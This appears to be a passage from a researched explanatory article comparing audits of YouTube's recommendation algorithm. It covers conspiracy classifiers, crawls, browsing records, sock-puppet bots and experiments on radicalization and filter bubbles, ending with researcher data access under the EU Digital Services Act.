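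Software also replaced most of the hand labeling. Faddoul and colleagues trained a classifier on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others. The conspiracy videos they chose largely explained events as secret plots, went against scientific consensus, relied on supposed inside information and could not be proved wrong. The classifier uses a video's title, description, tags, transcript and comments to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is conspiratorial. The researchers tested it on 340 videos they had labeled themselves, flagging every video that scored above 0.5. Of the flagged videos, 78% were conspiratorial (the classifier's precision), and it caught 86% of all the conspiratorial videos in the test (its recall).

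To correct for false alarms, the researchers weighted each flagged recommendation by the estimated likelihood that the video was conspiratorial. Ten recommendations of a video rated 0.8 add eight to the total, and a video rated below 0.5 adds nothing. The researchers made no correction for conspiracy videos the classifier missed, so their totals are probably too low. Comments account for nearly two-thirds of the rating, so it reflects a video's audience as much as its content. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier sometimes flags videos that debunk conspiracy theories.

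By this measure, conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of recommendations around the end of 2018. The share fell steadily from April 2019 to 3% at the start of June, then rose again. The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, because more people see a recommendation next to a popular video. The weighted share peaked at almost 6%, reached its low in May 2019 and then rose. By the end of the study, it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

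Faddoul and colleagues describe YouTube's reported cuts as mostly consistent with their own results. Their 40% doesn't disprove YouTube's 70%, because they counted recommendations and YouTube counted watch time. YouTube's figure also came from the autumn of 2019, before the end of the rebound. But the 70% was too optimistic as a measure of any lasting reduction in how often YouTube recommended conspiracy theories.

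The researchers suggest three possible causes for the rebound:

- video makers learned to get around the filter;
- YouTube replaced manual work with automation; or
- YouTube relaxed its standards because people were watching less or complaining.

They could not tell which was right.

YouTube applied the policy unevenly. The ten channels that supplied more than 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards, while five others, among them Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed conspiracy theories with ordinary videos, although the classifier's reliance on comments may have inflated their share. The crawler found few recommendations for the subjects YouTube had named in January, such as a flat earth, and none for conspiracy theories about the coronavirus. It still found many about QAnon, which holds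 that a secret group controls the American government. Faddoul and colleagues conclude that YouTube could detect such videos well and that its decisions about what to demote depend more on policy than on technology.

They also concede a point to Mohan, writing that YouTube overall "no longer" recommends videos more conspiratorial than the one a person has just watched. This counts against a rabbit hole in the default recommendations, at least by 2020. But they did find a filter bubble, in which the system was much more likely to recommend a conspiracy video after a person had watched one, though this tendency weakened during the study.

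Because the crawler had no viewing history, the researchers could not measure how much worse the bubble was for regular viewers of conspiracy videos, or whether personalized recommendations had improved at the same pace. Their channels covered only part of YouTube, and they missed videos that YouTube or the uploader had removed before the analysis. They had no data from before October 2018, so they could not check Chaslot's results from 2016. They also did not test whether the pursuit of watch time caused the peak.

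Even so, this is the strongest evidence to come from Chaslot's project. It follows the same kind of channel before and after a known change, so it depends less on a count of uploads than the election crawls did. Chaslot, one of YouTube's best-known critics, also endorsed the finding that the company had largely done what it promised. In March 2020 he said there was little false news about the coronavirus in English on YouTube, "a radical change", according to TNW's *Algorithm researcher says 'lying on YouTube is still a profitable business'* (2020). But in France, where YouTube had begun to extend the policy only a few months earlier, a man who said the virus was man-made had drawn nearly a million views in a few days.

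### The project in 2026

AlgoTransparency was funded by small grants and later by Chaslot's Mozilla fellowship. It worked mainly with journalists because the tool took time to explain, according to EU DisinfoLab. Chaslot hoped to hire a team to monitor several platforms and share the data with anyone who wanted it.

The project's website was still online in August 2026, with links to data from YouTube, Twitter and Google but no new results on its home page. AlgoTransparency still states there that the algorithm's real objective is to maximize watch time, although YouTube added other goals years earlier. It asks volunteers to report bad recommendations through a Mozilla tool or to install a browser extension from another group, Tracking Exposed, that collects the recommendations real users see.

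## What other researchers' audits found

Chaslot's crawls show what YouTube recommended to a program, but not what people went on to watch or what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else. Since 2019 other researchers have tried to find out through audits, which are tests of a system by outsiders who can observe only its outputs. Some used their own crawlers, some recorded real people's viewing, and some trained automated accounts or built a copy of the site.

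### Crawls without accounts

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, tested the idea that milder channels lead people to the far right. They sorted 349 channels into four groups:

- the Intellectual Dark Web, a set of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ;
- the Alt-lite, activists who flirt with white-supremacist ideas but deny holding them;
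- the Alt-right, which holds such ideas openly; and
- ordinary media channels.

Between May and July 2019, their crawler collected more than 2 million video recommendations and about 10,000 recommendations of whole channels, a separate feature of the site. The researchers simulated viewers who start in one group and follow five recommendations at random. Of those who started in the Alt-lite, about one in 25 came across an Alt-right channel through channel recommendations, compared with about one in 2,000 through video recommendations, the kind Chaslot criticized. Even the video figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations that led outside the channels in the study, and those made up more than three-quarters of the total.

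The comments showed more movement. Of the people who commented lightly on Alt-right videos in 2018, 23% had earlier commented only on the Alt-lite, while no more than 6% had come from the media channels. So part of the audience did move toward more extreme videos, but comments can't show whether recommendations caused this. Few viewers comment at all. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) pointed out in *Algorithmic Extremism* that Jordan Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views and about 10,000 comments.

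The timing of the crawl also matters. Conspiracy videos' share of recommendations, as measured by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, fell to its lowest level in May and June 2019, when Ribeiro and colleagues were collecting their data. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have promoted Alt-right videos more widely in the past.

Mark Ledwich, a software engineer, and Anna Zaitsev, a researcher at Berkeley, ran their own crawl of 816 political channels and came to a conclusion that directly contradicts Chaslot's. They estimated how often YouTube showed people each recommendation:

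impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × A's views × 10.

Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated impressions by multiplying a channel's views by the share of its recommendations that pointed to another channel, then by 10, the number of recommendations they counted beside each video. For example, if a channel has a million views and 5% of its recommendations point to Fox News, Fox News gets 500,000 impressions. They found that white-nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations, and that traffic flowed from them toward Fox News and other mainstream outlets. They concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content. However, they found partial support for filter bubbles, since recommendations tended to stay within a category or go to similar ones.

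Critics objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev's crawler was not logged in. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote, "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization" (quoted in Tubefilter, 2019). Ledwich and Zaitsev had argued that YouTube was unlikely to treat anonymous visitors very differently from users with accounts. But McCann pointed out in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* that Google's own papers list viewing history among the system's inputs. He thought the data were valuable and rewrote their abstract to apply only to new users without a history.

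Ledwich answered in a CJR interview that much of the research behind the radicalization theory also used anonymous data, because personalized data are so hard to get. According to Quartz, he and Zaitsev also wrote that conspiracy theorists were complaining that the algorithm sent their traffic to Fox News.

His first point is fair, and it applies to Chaslot's crawlers as well. But a crawl that finds no extreme videos proves less than one that finds some, because YouTube may still recommend many such videos to people who regularly watch them. Ledwich and Zaitsev's crawl is good evidence that YouTube's default recommendations did not favor extremists in late 2019, months after the company began demoting borderline content, but it can't show what anyone saw in 2016. Zaitsev was more cautious in an interview than in the paper, saying that "we don't really claim that it does deradicalize".

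### Records of real users

The best evidence from before the 2019 change comes from browsing records. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the market research company Nielsen's records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Far-right channels, including those of white nationalists and QAnon believers, accounted for 0.17% of viewing time in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019.

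In sessions of 20 videos or more, far-right videos were slightly more common near the beginning. If recommendations were drawing people toward these channels, the videos should turn up more often later, when the algorithm has had more chances to suggest them.

The researchers also checked which page each person had visited just before a far-right video. It was another YouTube video in 36% of cases and an outside website in 41%. They count YouTube's home page, which accounted for 8%, as an alternative to recommendation, although YouTube fills that page with recommendations too. Including it raises the share that could have come from recommendations to about 44%. The equivalent share for mainstream left-leaning videos is 51%, so far-right videos still depended less on recommendations.

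Far-right viewers were also about three times as likely as the average user to read far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people bring their tastes to YouTube, though someone who first acquired the taste on YouTube could show the same pattern. The data also omit videos that YouTube recommended but the person did not watch.

One of their results supports Chaslot's account of a feedback loop that starts with a small group of unusually heavy viewers. Far-right viewers were such a group, and the typical one watched up to almost twice as much per month as the typical viewer of left, center or right channels.

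Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, recorded people's browsing between July and December 2020. Of 1,181 participants, 6% watched extremist videos, and most of those had subscribed to extremist channels, according to Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023). The viewing was concentrated among people who had already expressed strong racial resentment and hostility to women. These viewers often arrived through links on other sites. The researchers defined what counts as falling into a rabbit hole and found little sign of it.

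The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported that people who watched these channels did get recommendations for more of the same. According to the Mozilla Foundation, YouTube replied that views of such content from recommendations had fallen by over 70% in the United States. If this is the figure YouTube published in 2019, it is a poor answer to the ADL's finding, because it left out recommendations from channels people subscribe to. Subscribers made up most of the audience for extremist channels in Chen and colleagues' sample.

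Browsing records reflect both what YouTube recommends and what people choose to watch. To remove the effect of people's choices, Megan Brown and colleagues at New York University had 527 people install a browser extension in the fall of 2020, open one of 25 starting videos and click on the recommendation in a fixed position, such as always the third, for 20 steps. YouTube's recommendations were still responding to the participants' real viewing histories.

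By the end, liberals and conservatives were getting slightly different recommendations that overlapped a great deal. Fourteen people, or about 3%, ended up in what the researchers defined as a rabbit hole, where the recommendations had little variety and were further to one side than 95% of all recommendations in the study. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* also reports a mild drift toward conservative videos, whatever the user's politics, that was larger than the difference between liberals and conservatives. The researchers couldn't tell whether the algorithm favored conservative videos or YouTube simply had more of them. The same uncertainty weakened Chaslot's election crawl.

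### Trained accounts and experiments

Sock puppets are crawlers that first watch videos to build up a viewing history. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer? Auditing and Mitigating Ideological Biases in YouTube Recommendations* (2022), Haroon and colleagues argue that crawlers without a history probably underestimate radicalization, because they never set off the feedback loop between viewing and recommendations. They ran 100,000 sock puppets and concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues, summarizing the study in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), report that the videos became only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations.

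Even a trained puppet that receives extreme recommendations doesn't prove that the algorithm made anyone's viewing more extreme. The person it imitates might have chosen worse without help. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment around this problem. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of them with far-right tastes, from records made between October 2021 and December 2022. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the person had really watched. The others took YouTube's suggestions: one always chose the top video in the "Up next" list, one picked at random from the list and one picked at random from the home page. The researchers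 defined

user preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the videos the recommendations led to.

The experiment scored videos on a scale where higher means further right, and measured a person's preference as the average score of the videos they chose minus the average for a bot that followed "Up next". If the person's videos average 0.20 and the bot's average 0.12, the preference is 0.08. The difference was positive on average for all three kinds of bot and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers, so following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than people's own choices did. When a bot that had been watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the home page.

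This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube in the 2020s was pushing partisan viewers toward more extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about how they became partisan. The bots copied the histories of people who had already been using YouTube with its recommendations on, perhaps for years. If those recommendations helped form their tastes, the formula counts that influence as the user's own preference. The researchers also appear to have classified each history by all 120 videos, including the 60 that served as the benchmark. If so, users classified as far-right were selected partly because they kept watching far-right videos during the benchmark, which would make almost any alternative look moderate by comparison.

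Ledwich's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum shows that his underlying disagreement with Chaslot is about responsibility. If YouTube radicalized more people than a site with no recommendations would, because some users click on radical videos whenever they appear, Ledwich would attribute that to user demand. Chaslot objects to this reasoning, which he remembers his colleagues using to blame users. The experiments can measure how much difference the recommendations make, but they can't settle how to divide the blame between YouTube for offering a radical video and the viewer for choosing to watch it.

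Liu and colleagues measured people's opinions as well as what they watched. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In the first three, each person saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. Some people got balanced recommendations, two on each side of the issue. Others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

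The slanted lists changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. The largest significant shift in opinion in these three experiments was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video, and most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, some people watched a sequence of increasingly extreme videos. Across all four experiments, the researchers found only minimal changes in attitude.

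The experiments also tested whether one-sided recommendations hold people's attention, as YouTube's critics usually assume. With slanted recommendations, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, while moderates who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner in another. The average visit lasted 23 minutes, so both effects were large. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" leaned somewhat liberal and disliked getting more conservative videos. If so, one-sided recommendations increase watch time only when the system correctly guesses which side a viewer prefers.

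The researchers made the lists more slanted than YouTube's own, so the results don't depend entirely on how the algorithm behaved after 2019, though they do depend on the choice of topics and the short visits. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues avoided topics such as vaccines and white nationalism, which are closer to Chaslot's examples than the minimum wage is. The man Chaslot met on the bus had also been watching for far longer than 23 minutes.

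Two audits published in 2026 apply these designs in France and Kyrgyzstan. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* examines the 2022 presidential campaign in France, where Chaslot ran his 2017 crawl. Its sock puppets start in YouTube's national news section, let autoplay choose four more videos and record 20 recommendations at each step. This avoids a weakness of Chaslot's method, which depended on the phrases he searched for. *Empire Amplifier* describes an audit run from computers in Kyrgyzstan, with the browser set to Kyrgyz, that covers the home page, search results and autoplay as well as the list beside the video. Nearly all the earlier audits concern American politics in English, and Ballard (2023) argues in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem* that dangerous videos spread particularly in communities that speak other languages.

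*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (2026) proposes a way to test whether reading political news on other sites changes what YouTube recommends. If it does, it becomes harder to defend the distinction browsing studies make between users' outside tastes and YouTube's influence. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) treats extremism as a product of what creators supply and what viewers want, with the platform giving both incentives. Chaslot describes a loop with the same parts but gives the algorithm a larger role.

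### Why the results differ

The audits disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Audit | Period | Viewing history | What counted as extreme | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | May–July 2019 | None | Alt-right channels | Milder channels |
| Ledwich and Zaitsev | Late 2019 | None | White-nationalist and conspiracy channels | Recommendations in the other direction |
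| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing records | 2016–2019 | Real | Far-right channels | Earlier in the session, and other websites |
| Brookings (Brown and colleagues) | Fall 2020 | Real | The most one-sided recommendations | Earlier in the chain |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | Histories from 2021–2022 | Copied from real people | Partisan channels | The person's own choices |
| Liu and colleagues | 2021–2024 | Not used | One-sided videos on two issues | Balanced recommendations |

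A study's choice of comparison can reverse its conclusion. A far-right viewer's recommendations may be more extreme than the average American's but more moderate than what that viewer would have picked. *Radical Filter Bubbles* (Reed, Whitter and colleagues, 2019) compared platforms instead, and found that YouTube's recommender system was the only one in the study that prioritized extremist material. Study designs vary so much that *Systematic review*, which covers 23 studies of YouTube's recommendations from 2013 to 2021, describes the results side by side without combining them into one estimate.

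An audit's findings also depend on how it classifies videos. Most of these audits place channels or videos on a scale from left to right, where a film about a flat earth or a miracle cure has no obvious position. YouTube could recommend many such videos without changing a partisan score. Labeling whole channels also misses the occasional conspiracy video on an otherwise ordinary channel. Faddoul and colleagues found that many of the conspiracy recommendations that remained after 2019 were for videos of this kind.

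Chaslot's original claim is hard to test, mainly because all the data except the Nielsen records and the old comments come from after YouTube's January 2019 promise. If the audits find few rabbit holes, Chaslot may have been wrong, or YouTube may have fixed what he complained about. The Nielsen records are evidence against a large general pull toward the far right between 2016 and 2018, but they can't show how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos in those years, which is what his crawls measured.

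Several researchers who found little radicalization warn that even rare cases can do harm. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos in an average month between 2016 and 2019, although the far-right audience was a tiny share of users. Brown and colleagues' 3% would be about 1.6 million of the 55 million Americans who regularly get news on YouTube, but this is an illustration rather than an estimate, because few people click through 20 recommendations by a fixed rule. Researchers quoted in Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* also argue that small effects add up over a vast number of users and many years. Brendan Nyhan, one of Chen's co-authors, told Reason (2022) that people have overstated the algorithm's role since 2019, but that YouTube still chooses to host extremist channels and let people subscribe to them.

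### What data researchers can obtain

Outsiders can get a video's title, channel and view count through YouTube's programming interface while the video is still available. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked up the videos in the browsing records they were studying, 20% were no longer available, so they had to estimate the political leaning of those videos. Researchers can also crawl the site, buy browsing records or ask volunteers to install a browser extension. None of these methods reveals how many times YouTube recommended a video across all users. Quartz asked YouTube whether it would release these counts and got no reply. When The New York Times reported on research into radicalization in Brazil, YouTube said its internal data contradicted the findings but declined to share the data, according to CJR.

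Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, now also lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms, including YouTube. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures platforms take against them. A national regulator assesses each application and sends the request to the company, which can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. The procedure took effect in October 2025.

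A researcher could use it to ask how often YouTube recommended particular videos in France or Germany, and to whom, which is close to what Chaslot has demanded. It is less likely to settle the argument about 2016, because the Act doesn't require YouTube to have kept its recommendation records from that year, and his best-known crawl concerned an American election.
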